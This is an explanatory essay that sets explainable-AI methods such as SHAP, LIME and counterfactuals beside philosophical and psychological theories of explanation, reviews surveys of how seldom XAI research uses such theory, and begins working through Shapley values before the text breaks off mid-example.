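# Explanation theory and explainable AI: why methods rarely use it, and whether one theoretical foundation is possible

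## Theories of explanation and the methods used to explain AI models

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand how an AI model behaves and why it gives its outputs. Work on this problem began before the term existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, recommended antimicrobial drugs by applying hand-written rules, and it could explain a recommendation by listing the rules it had used. A neural network has no such rules to list, because it learns from examples by gradually adjusting numerical weights. A large network has so many weights, none with a meaning of its own, that a reader would learn almost nothing from a complete printout. Philosophers of science have argued since 1948 over what an explanation is. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) compares that debate with the one in XAI and reports a widespread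 belief that XAI still lacks a convincing unifying foundation.

An invented loan refusal makes the differences concrete. A bank feeds applications to a neural network, which returns a score, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €12,000 and has missed two payments. The score is 0.38 and the bank refuses. Suppose that, over ordinary applicants, the network's many weights happen to amount to a simple rule that nobody at the bank knows:

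score = 0.60 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt − 0.14 × missed payments

with income and debt in thousands of euros. Real networks seldom reduce to anything so short, but the rule allows some arithmetic.

### The methods

If the bank had used that formula openly, or a short list of rules, its model would have been readable by design. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observe that managers can understand a simple model such as logistic regression and defend its results to shareholders and regulators, but cannot do so with deep networks. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is produced for a model that has already been trained.

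The commonest kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, one such method, feeds the network many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a linear model to the scores that come back; here it would roughly recover the three weights in the formula. Gradient methods compute the same slopes by calculus, as the rate at which the score changes with each input. SHAP, the most widely used method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and the average one. For a linear formula, the simplest version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average:

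| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€ thousands) | 30 | 34 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Debt (€ thousands) | 12 | 8 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.21 |

The contributions add up to −0.33, which is the whole distance from the average score of 0.71 down to 0.38.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would change the output. This applicant would have reached 0.50 with €6,000 less debt or €12,000 more income, and would have exceeded it with one fewer missed payment. Counterfactual methods usually search for the smallest sufficient change, which depends on how their developers weigh a missed payment against a thousand euros.

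Concept-based methods explain a model's output using concepts that a person would use instead of raw inputs. A researcher might check whether activity inside the network separates applicants in financial distress from the rest, and then whether that activity affects the score. Mechanistic interpretability examines the network in more detail and tries to establish which parts do what. In the loan example, a researcher might find that one group of units detects missed payments and another combines this information with the applicant's debt.

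Any of these methods can be wrong about the network. Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and what the model actually does. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, warn that many post-hoc methods simplify the model or observe it only from outside, so the result may reflect correlations in the data or quirks of the method. LIME has a further problem because it explains one model with another, simpler one. Mattioli and colleagues point out that someone has to show why the simpler model counts as an explanation of the original, and most simpler models come with no such guarantee.

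### Derivation from laws

The philosophical theories mostly address why something happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes this from other things people call explaining, such as giving the meaning of a word or justifying a decision. A refused applicant may well want a justification, but an account of how the network arrived at 0.38 doesn't establish whether a bank should base its lending on that number.

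The modern debate starts from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They divided an explanation into the explanandum, a sentence describing the phenomenon in question, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it. The explanans contains statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. It has to meet four requirements:

- the explanandum follows from it by logic;
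- the derivation actually needs the laws;
- observation or experiment could in principle test it;
- it is true.

This is the deductive-nomological (DN) model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, and both movements follow from the laws of thermal expansion, the poor conductivity of glass, and the fact that the glass warms first. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction share this logic and differ only in whether the phenomenon is already known. They considered an explanation fully adequate only if someone with the same premises could have predicted the event.

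The loan refusal fits the DN scheme if the network's formula can count as a law. The applicant's three figures are the conditions, and 0.38 follows from them and the formula. Schuster and Boge report a similar argument by Erasmus and colleagues, who conclude that neural networks are explainable in the DN sense. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network embodies a law at all, and they object that the argument has no connection to what XAI researchers do. The second objection seems stronger. If a million weights replaced the formula, the derivation would still be valid, but it wouldn't help the applicant understand the refusal. Schuster and Boge express this dilemma using Anders Søgaard's idea that a good explanation minimises a weighted sum of its discrepancy from the original model and its own size. The full derivation has zero discrepancy but is extremely large.

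Philosophers used the example of a flagpole to show a deeper fault. A pole of height h, with the sun at angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. One can derive the shadow's length from the height, the angle and the laws of optics, which seems to explain it. But h = s × tan θ is equally valid, so one can also derive the height from the shadow. That derivation meets all four requirements, but hardly anyone accepts that the shadow explains the pole's height. Similarly, in the loan example, one can use the formula to derive a debt of exactly €12,000 from the score of 0.38, the income and the missed payments, but the score does not explain the debt.

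The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". He gave the example of a sound argument: all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The pills have nothing to do with the result. Likewise, every cat owner with this applicant's figures scores 0.38, but owning a cat doesn't affect the score.

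### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

Most philosophers concluded that the DN model had left out causation, but they took longer to agree on what to add. Salmon first tried a statistical account, in which a property C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). The pills are therefore irrelevant to why a man doesn't become pregnant, since they make no difference to the probability of pregnancy among men. The account also allows explanations of improbable events, which Hempel's extension of the DN model to statistical laws had excluded.

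However, statistical patterns alone do not determine causes. Suppose people with more debt miss more payments, but this correlation disappears among people with the same income. Low income may cause both the debt and the missed payments, or heavy debt may lead people to lose their jobs, with the lower income then causing missed payments. Both explanations fit this pattern, but clearing the debt would prevent missed payments only if the second is true.

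Salmon's second theory required an explanation to trace the physical processes and interactions leading to an event. A real causal process can carry a mark along with it, as a baseball in flight carries a scuff, while a shadow cannot. Christopher Hitchcock objected that a billiard ball carries both its momentum and the chalk from the cue, and nothing in the theory identifies momentum as the property that matters. Salmon later conceded the point. The objection applies directly to software, because a log of every operation between the application form and the score traces the whole process without showing which operations mattered.

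A later group, the new mechanists, turned from physics to the life sciences. They explain an outcome by describing the organised parts that produce it, as biologists explain a nerve impulse by the ion channels in a cell's membrane. This is the philosophical approach closest to mechanistic interpretability, and its dispute over how much detail an explanation needs has carried over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Carl Craver regards a model that omits relevant molecular detail as a mere "mechanism sketch", while his critics reply that omitting detail can improve an explanation.

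James Woodward's interventionist account has had the most influence on causal approaches to XAI. An intervention is an ideal experimental change to one variable, C, that can affect another, E, only through C. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. Explaining why E has the value e requires a true causal generalisation E = f(C), the actual value of C, from which e follows, and information on how E would have changed had C been different. The last requirement is new, and it answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

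On this account, the formula and the applicant's figures explain the refusal because they show what the score would have been with less debt or more income. The cat does not help explain it, because giving the cat away would not change the score. Deriving the debt from the score does not explain the debt either, because editing the score would not change what the applicant owes. The formula also does not have to be a law. Woodward (1997) distinguishes laws from invariant relationships, which hold under some range of changes and may fail outside it, as the force law of a spring fails once the spring breaks. Similarly, the bank's formula may hold for ordinary applicants but fail for someone who owes half a million.

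An intervention can mean changing the network's input or changing the applicant's circumstances, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Typing 6 in place of 12 into the debt field raises the score to 0.50. Repaying €6,000 may not, if the applicant has to sell the car needed for work and then earns less. The first intervention explains the network, but working out the effects of the second also requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake raise a different objection. They argue that Woodward's criterion always favours the lowest level of description, since a more detailed description can be used to answer more what-if questions. If they are right, the million weights would be a better explanation than the three-term formula, but Woodward disputes their argument.

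### Unification and context

In Michael Friedman's and Philip Kitcher's theories, explaining means accounting for more with less across a whole body of knowledge. For Kitcher, science explains by repeatedly using a few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions, with strict limits on how the patterns may be filled in. This is why he denies that the flagpole's shadow explains its height. People already explain the sizes of things by how they came about. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would yield fewer, because many objects cast no shadow. Similarly, the loan refusal is explained if it falls under the pattern that covers all the bank's decisions, whereas a special reason for this one applicant would add a pattern and gain nothing.

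Eric Barnes found a case where the unification theory cannot distinguish an explanation from a mere derivation. Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, so deriving the planets' present motion from their future positions is just as unified as deriving their future positions from their present motion, but only the second seems explanatory. Unity still has appeal in XAI. Schuster and Boge see this appeal in the information bottleneck framework, a general theory of how networks learn that has turned out to fit only a limited class of networks.

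Bas van Fraassen argued that earlier theories of explanation all failed because they left out context. In 1980 he described explanation as "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". In his account, an explanation answers a why-question, which consists of a topic P (the fact), a contrast class X (the alternatives the asker has in mind) and a relevance relation R (the sort of answer wanted). A good answer is true and favours P over the rest of X.

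The loan example shows how much the contrast can matter. Suppose a neighbour with the same debt and the same missed payments earns €45,000, scores 0.53 and gets the loan. Then the answer to "why me and not my neighbour?" is income, the feature that SHAP ranked last because it compared the applicant with the average. Suppose instead that a year ago the applicant had missed only one payment and, all else equal, scored 0.52. Then the answer to "why now and not last year?" is the second missed payment. The relevance relation varies too. An engineer wants causes, whereas a lawyer may want whatever the rules prescribe. According to a legal analysis of EU requirements by Bibal and colleagues, cited in Sovrano and Vitali's *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), an explanation of a fully automated decision should cover the main features used, all the features processed, the decision itself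 and the model's underlying logic.

Kitcher and Salmon replied that van Fraassen had placed no constraint on R, so one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the hour of someone's death by the position of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that accepted science excludes such relations, but this defence helps less with neural networks, for which there is no settled science. The older theories also survive the variety of questions people ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can easily grant this variety. They would be in trouble only if the correct answer to a completely specified question still depended on who was asking. A comparison with the neighbour and a comparison with last year's application raise different questions, and both can be answered from the formula.

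### How people explain things to each other

Psychologists study what people offer and accept as explanations. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, summarised by Mattioli and colleagues, brought several findings from psychology to XAI. Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the alternative, called the foil, unstated. People select one or two causes from a long causal history, and their selection is biased. Explaining is a social act, and causes matter more to listeners than probabilities do.

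Contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ, although XAI papers often use the terms interchangeably. The contrastive question "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" can have a purely factual answer, such as that the applicant had missed two payments and successful applicants had missed none, whereas a counterfactual explanation always describes a situation that did not occur.

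People are somewhat consistent in what they select. Tania Lombrozo found that they prefer relationships that stay stable as circumstances change. Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng found that, with a single candidate cause C for an effect E, people favour the level of description that maximises Δp = P(E | C) − P(E | not C). If the bank refuses 80 per cent of applicants with missed payments and 20 per cent of those without, Δp is 0.6. A narrower or broader description of the cause might raise or lower it. A philosophical theory of explanation could also have included such a criterion.

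Mueller and colleagues apply norms of conversation to explanation, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear and give the right amount of information. Explaining what listeners already know can mislead them by suggesting that they may not have understood it. The review also cites experiments in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation.

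By these standards, the bank's best reply is short: "You missed two payments. If you had missed only one, we would have approved the loan." It contrasts the refusal with a foil, the loan being approved, and leaves out other factors. The applicant would find this reply just as satisfying if the network had ignored missed payments, so a satisfying explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model.

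### Three meanings of "foundation"

Researchers who say that XAI lacks a foundation may mean any of three things. One is that it lacks a shared definition of explanation. Sovrano and Vitali list five current definitions from rival philosophical traditions: a description of causes, an answer to a contrastive why-question, an answer intended to produce understanding, a repair to someone's mental model, and something that makes a person's beliefs more coherent. A printout of the network's computation could describe causes without repairing anyone's mental model.

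Another is a shared formalism, a mathematical language for stating and comparing methods. Van Fraassen's triple of topic, contrast class and relevance relation is a modest example. It can express the engineer's question and the lawyer's in the same notation, but the astral influence case shows that such notation may rule out very little.

The last is a shared test of whether an explanation is correct. Schuster and Boge call its absence the ground-truth problem, since there is usually no independent record of the right explanation to check a method's output against. Existing quality measures do not provide a shared test because, by Sovrano and Vitali's classification, they follow different theories of explanation and so measure different things.

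Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Two researchers could agree to test every claim about the loan by changing the inputs and watching the score. The SHAP table and the advice about €6,000 of debt would both pass, but the researchers could still disagree about which one explains the refusal. The mathematical candidates for a foundation also provide different things. Shapley's axioms define a fair division of credit among features, logic can prove that certain features guarantee an output, and category theory, a general mathematics of structure, mainly provides a language.

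## How rarely XAI research draws on explanation theory, and why

Developers of explanation methods have many theories of explanation to choose from, but few seem to base their methods on one. Several research teams have tried to measure how few, but their figures are hard to compare because they counted different things: citations of research on explanation, methods built on that research, formal definitions of explainability, and tests with people. These measures can give different results, since a paper may cite Hempel in its introduction without using his work, and a method that began as a hunch may still be tested carefully with users.

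### Citations and user studies

In 2017 the organisers of a workshop on XAI asked researchers to suggest related work and posted a list of 23 papers. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, checked how far these papers drew on the social sciences. They set aside one paper, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about XAI. A paper earned one point if it cited research, based on behavioural experiments, on how people explain things, and two points if it also described an algorithm derived from such research.

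Miller and colleagues say in their text that four of the 17 papers cited relevant research and that one of these built a model on it. Their table instead lists five, four with one point and one with two. The paper with two points is a survey of explanation in case-based reasoning (a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting old solutions), so it is doubtful that any paper on the list presented a new method built on theory. Eleven papers scored zero, and Miller and colleagues could not trace a reference in the last one.

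They call this a "light scan", and 17 papers are too few to represent a whole field. They did not pick the papers to suit their argument, though, because they had not contributed to the list. The scoring rule is a bigger problem. It counted only research with behavioural experiments, so a method built on Woodward's account of causation would have scored zero. LIME did score zero, although its developers had run a series of experiments to learn how people judge explanations. Four of the 14 papers with something to evaluate had used data from human behaviour.

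Miller had by then drafted the longer survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences*, published in a journal in 2019. XAI researchers do cite it. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 XAI papers written up to the end of 2022 and ranked the works they cite. Miller's survey receives 0.4 per cent of the citations that computer science XAI papers make to other computer science papers, compared with 1.4 per cent for the paper that introduced LIME.

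Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" receives 6.4 per cent of the same papers' citations to philosophy, more than any other work. Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 article receives 3.5 per cent, even though Miller and colleagues had advised XAI researchers to discount its model because later work had found it inconsistent. These percentages don't show how many XAI papers cite any philosophy, or whether the papers that cite the 1948 article use its model or only mention it as history.

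Even user evaluations, which test explanations on people, contain "hardly any insights from cognitive or social sciences", according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). The review covers 97 papers with such evaluations from five years of leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. Between them the papers cite more than 3,000 works, about 50 of which appear in at least ten of the reference lists. Rong and colleagues classed twelve of these common references as XAI methods and three as theory: Miller's survey and two guides to designing XAI systems. However, they don't report how many of the 97 papers cite psychology.

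The number of XAI papers that include a test with people is harder to establish. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 XAI papers from a large database for phrases about human testing, then read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included a test of their method with people, which is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

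That figure is almost certainly too low. The search matched words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", but it omitted "user study", the usual name for such a test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated their method with users. Their comments on quality are more persuasive than their headline figure. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they found the output explainable.

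### A count of 617 machine learning papers

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) made the most recent large count in *Position*, which argues that explainability research should put foundations ahead of ad hoc methods. They took 617 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, from the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

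To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of these more than 12,000 questions themselves and agreed with it on 22, or 88 per cent. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Even if 88 per cent is exactly right and applies to every question, the errors could shift the results a long way. The last column below shows how far, depending on whether the model tended to wrongly say "yes" or wrongly say "no".

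| What the paper claims | Reported share | Possible share if 12% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A new method is its main contribution | 77% | 65–89% |
| It tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% | 44–68% |
| It formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% | 1–23% |
| It includes a user study | 11% | 1–23% |

New methods dominate however the results are interpreted. The two figures of 11 per cent show only that formal definitions and user studies are uncommon. The results vary little between conferences, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since the same model may have made the same mistakes throughout. In a further check on 79 computer vision papers and 108 language processing papers, the model found user studies in about 19 per cent of the vision papers and about 20 per cent of the language papers. It found formal definitions in none of the vision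 papers and about 4 per cent of the language papers.

The wording of the questions matters too. The question about definitions specified a "formal mathematical definition", so a method derived from psychology but described in words would count as having none, while a formula with no rationale could count as a definition. About 20 per cent of the papers were presented as mainly theoretical, but when Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the theory usually dealt with matters peripheral to explainability.

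Only a quarter of the papers in the sample claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanation of black-box models, and half about models that are interpretable by construction. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report how many papers in other branches of machine learning propose new methods, so the 77 per cent may reflect machine learning conferences as much as XAI.

### Research on users

XAI research is different in information systems, which studies how organisations and their staff use technology. *Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026) reviewed 44 XAI studies from this field and found that the theories they use are mostly psychological and cognitive. One example is cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task.

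This does not contradict the other counts, because Herz and Klesel included only studies with human participants and looked at the theories behind outcomes such as trust and performance. A researcher can use cognitive fit theory to predict whether loan officers will work better with a table or a chart of SHAP values, but that theory played no part in how SHAP calculates the values. Even in user-centred work, often only a minority of papers deal with theory. *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Suffian, Stepin and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers on human-centred XAI and listed 11 of them, including Miller's survey, under cognitive and sociotechnical theories.

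XAI methods depend on assumptions about explanation even when their developers state no theory. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that these include assumptions about whether an explanation exists to be found and whether anyone can know it, and that they affect how far an explanation is valid in a given domain. The SHAP table for the refused loan, for instance, rests on the assumptions that each feature has its own share of the result and that the average applicant is the right comparison. Such assumptions amount to an informal theory, which is hard to check when the developer leaves it unstated.

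### Possible causes

Miller and colleagues blame the people who build the systems. They borrow the idea from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which argues that programmers produce awkward software because they make the design decisions and design for themselves. Miller and colleagues argue that XAI researchers similarly build explanations that satisfy other AI researchers. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, and Suffian and colleagues likewise say that many algorithms are based on their developers' intuition about what makes a good explanation.

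The charge is plausible, but none of these authors tested it, for instance by asking developers how they chose a design. The closest evidence is a questionnaire that Moshkovitz and colleagues gave to 43 researchers and practitioners, 34 of whom had used post-hoc methods. Asked about a recent project, 21 of the 34 said their explanations were meant for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 named experts in other fields and 10 named non-experts (they could choose more than one). Many developers who design for people like themselves may therefore have the right audience in mind. Their intuition could still mislead them, since Moshkovitz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

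Another cause is that people choose methods for convenience, and the same questionnaire provides the most direct evidence for this. Eighteen of the 34 respondents picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while only 10 mentioned rigorous research. Six of the nine respondents who used only inherently interpretable models mentioned it. The sample is small, and 24 of the 34 worked in universities, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. The questionnaire also covered the choice of existing methods, not the design of new ones. But if users seldom ask for rigorous backing, developers have less reason to provide it.

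Researchers may also get more credit for a new method than for a definition or a careful evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat problem formulation and evaluation design as contributions in their own right, which implies that reviewers now undervalue them. The large share of new methods fits this explanation, but the 617 papers had all been accepted. Showing that reviewers prefer methods to theory would also require looking at rejected submissions, so this cause is still conjecture.

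The expense of user studies is a more obvious obstacle. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention it only "anecdotally", but the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed indicate how many participants are needed. When each participant sees only one version of an explanation, a study usually needs at least 30 people, and one with five versions recruited 1,250. Specialists are harder to find: one medical study had 14 professionals and another had five radiologists. This helps explain why few papers test their methods on people. However, researchers in human-computer interaction face the same costs and run user studies more often, so the customs of each field must matter too. Researchers also don't need participants to state what an explanation is supposed to achieve.

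Outside demand for explanations accounts for the growth of XAI better than for its neglect of theory. According to Martens and colleagues, people generally trace the term XAI to a DARPA project. The agency did not encourage researchers to ignore users. Its 2016 call for proposals asked for techniques suited to "more intensive human evaluations", a request Miller and colleagues quote with approval, and it later received the review of psychological research by Mueller and colleagues.

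European law is the other cause often suggested. Rong and colleagues found that user-study papers often mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because of the debate over whether it gives people a right to an explanation. Suffian and colleagues attribute a surge of interest in XAI to the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, but do not test the link. They counted five human-centred papers in 2018, the year the GDPR began to apply, and six in 2019, with a steep rise only in 2022. Jacovi found bursts of growth in XAI papers outside computer science in 2016 and 2018, which coincide with the DARPA call and the GDPR. But there was another burst in 2021, and matching dates are weak evidence of a cause. Only three of the 34 respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal. Deadlines and legal pressure may have favoured quick methods over slow theory, but none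 of these surveys tests that idea.

The last cause is that most of the theories don't specify an algorithm. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, call theory-driven XAI "a nascent area" and say its major challenge is translating theories into computational frameworks. Psychologists have found, for example, that people tend to pick out abnormal events as causes. A developer who wants the bank's system to do the same must first decide what counts as abnormal. Two missed payments are unusual among all applicants but may be ordinary among those with low incomes, and the psychological finding doesn't settle which group to compare the applicant with. Miller and colleagues admit that making explanations contrastive isn't easy either, because a system may be unable to determine easily which alternative the person has in mind.

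The theories are also in dispute. A developer who relied on Hempel and Oppenheim's model would have built on an account that most philosophers later abandoned. Miller and colleagues say much the same of Harold Kelley's covariation model, a once influential psychological theory of how people attribute causes. Martens and colleagues say that what counts as a "good" explanation is an ill-defined problem, because it depends on the recipient, the goal and the circumstances.

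There is solid evidence for these difficulties, but less that they put developers off, many of whom may never have looked at explanation theory. Miller and colleagues note that the social sciences have produced several hundred articles on explanation and that AI researchers can't be expected to master them on top of their own field. The success of SHAP suggests that researchers are more likely to adopt a theory if it gives them a usable formula. The Shapley value came from outside AI with its mathematics already worked out, and XAI researchers have used it more widely than any philosophical theory of explanation.

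### Whether methods can come before theory

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the reply that this may not be a problem, because methods usually precede theory in machine learning. Engineers found the network designs and training procedures that made deep learning work before anyone could explain their success, and the theory is still incomplete. XAI researchers could likewise try many methods, keep the useful ones and later work out what these have in common. New methods also bring quick feedback, whereas foundations may take years. Many existing methods are also broken or misleading, so a theory generalised from them might preserve their faults.

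Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a way to measure success. If a new image classifier labelled more test pictures correctly than the old one, everyone could see the improvement, even without a theory. They argue that XAI lacks "a clear empirical signal of progress", so further ad hoc methods are more likely to add to the confusion than to resolve it.

The evidence on faithfulness, the property that XAI papers most often test, supports them. Researchers have several tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. They can scramble the model's weights to see whether the map changes, alter the highlighted parts to see whether the output changes, or retrain the model on altered images. A method can pass one test and fail another, and researchers have not agreed on how to decide which result counts.

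User satisfaction is no substitute for checking an explanation's quality. In the questionnaire, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, yet 15 of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of these eight assumed they were because they matched their expectations.

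But some XAI studies do have a clear measure of success. Rong and colleagues describe studies that measure how many bugs people find with the help of an explanation, how well they predict a model's output, or how accurately a person and an AI system decide together. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 benchmark of sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into features that researchers hope to interpret. Simpler techniques steered the behaviour of language models better than these features did, and researchers could establish this without first agreeing on what an explanation is. The methods-first approach therefore looks reasonable where a task supplies a shared test of success, even without a shared definition of explanation, and weak where a paper promises only "insight" or "trust".

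Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" broadly, to include evaluation as well as definitions, and they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods. They mainly criticise methods that claim to help a particular group of people, and largely exempt research on the internals of models that aims at scientific understanding. That exemption could cover many papers, since 19 per cent of those they counted were mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

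Their practical proposal is a checklist with five questions for any paper on explainability:

- Does it define its objective precisely?
- Could an experiment refute its claims?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the objective?
- Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
- Does it evaluate the method with people in that setting?

Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as a good example of the precise objective they want. The advice that the refused applicant needs €6,000 less debt does well on the first three questions, because it has an exact target and anyone with access to the network can test it by changing the debt figure. The last question is harder to answer, because the bank would have to find out whether applicants understand the advice and can act on it.

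Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend reading philosophy and psychology, but their checklist doesn't require either. Miller and colleagues want developers to start from what is known about how people explain things to each other, then test the result on people. A method designed entirely by intuition would fail that standard, but it could satisfy all five items on the checklist.

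## Shapley values as a basis for feature attribution

SHAP is the best-known attribution method that starts by stating the conditions attributions should meet. Its developers derived the scores from those conditions using a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 about how to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly. The theorem is sound, but a fair division of proceeds may not amount to an explanation.

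### Dividing a payoff

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that any group S could earn without the others. Suppose Ann could earn €100 a day alone, Ben could earn €40, and together they could earn €200. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, each adds €100. If Ben starts, he adds €40 and Ann adds €160. The Shapley value averages what each player adds over all possible orders of arrival, so Ann gets €130 and Ben €70. In general, player i receives

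φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group, and the first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N), the amount everyone earns together.
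- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** a player's share of two games combined is the sum of the shares in each.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. Any game is a sum of simple games, in each of which a particular team earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, the dummy axiom gives players outside the team nothing, while symmetry and efficiency split the amount equally within the team. By additivity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simple games. Ann and Ben's game consists of €100 for Ann, €40 for Ben and €60 that they can earn only together. Each gets half of the €60, so Ann's total is again €130 and Ben's is €70.

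### From players to features

Treating features as players raises a difficulty: Ann can work without Ben, but a network can't process an application with no debt figure. Someone has to decide what the output would be if only some features were known. Lundberg and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, define SHAP scores using the expected output of the model f when the features in S have the values they have in the input x:

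v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

For the refused loan applicant, the expected score with no features fixed is the average score, 0.71. If the features vary independently, fixing missed payments at two lowers it to 0.50, also fixing the debt lowers it to 0.42, and fixing the income as well gives the actual score of 0.38. The bank's formula is linear, so each feature changes the expected score by the same amount whatever order they are fixed in. For most models the order matters, so the Shapley formula averages each feature's change over all possible orders.

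Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, restated the axioms for models. Local accuracy, the sum property, requires attributions to add up to the output minus a baseline. Missingness requires zero attribution for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before, the feature's attribution must not fall. They claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that symmetry follows from consistency.

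Van Batenburg (2025) showed with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* that the claim about symmetry is wrong. A rule under which Ann always arrives first illustrates the problem. It gives Ann and Ben €100 each, pays out the full amount and never lowers a player's share when that player adds more. But Ben gets all of the €60 that they can earn only together, even though both are equally necessary for it. The theorem holds once symmetry is restored as a separate axiom, and van Batenburg gives the full proof that was missing from the original paper. SHAP scores don't change, because they were already symmetric. Sarpong and Commey's survey still states the theorem without the axiom.

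Exact calculation for n features requires the value of all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is generally infeasible when n is more than about 20. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the solution to a linear regression in which each set of features has a particular weight, so software can estimate the values from a sample of sets rather than all of them. LIME also fits a linear model, but its usual weights don't produce Shapley values.

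### A three-feature example

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP scores can mislead even when the calculation is exact. Their main example is a small decision tree, for which Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, had supplied a story. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up, using three features: whether the student is an honours student (feature 1), whether the student comes from an urban household (feature 2), and whether the student's field is humanities, arts or sciences (feature 3). The model works as follows:

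- every honours student gets a prediction of 1;
- an arts student who is not an honours student gets 7 if urban and 4 if not;
- everyone else gets 0.

The student in question is an urban honours student in the sciences, so the prediction is 1. Honours status alone guarantees it. There are twelve possible combinations of features, and the example treats them as equally likely. The value of a set is then the average prediction over the combinations that match this student on the features in the set:

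| Features fixed | Predictions averaged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All twelve, totalling 17 | 17/12 |
| 1 (honours) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 (urban) | 0, 7, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 |
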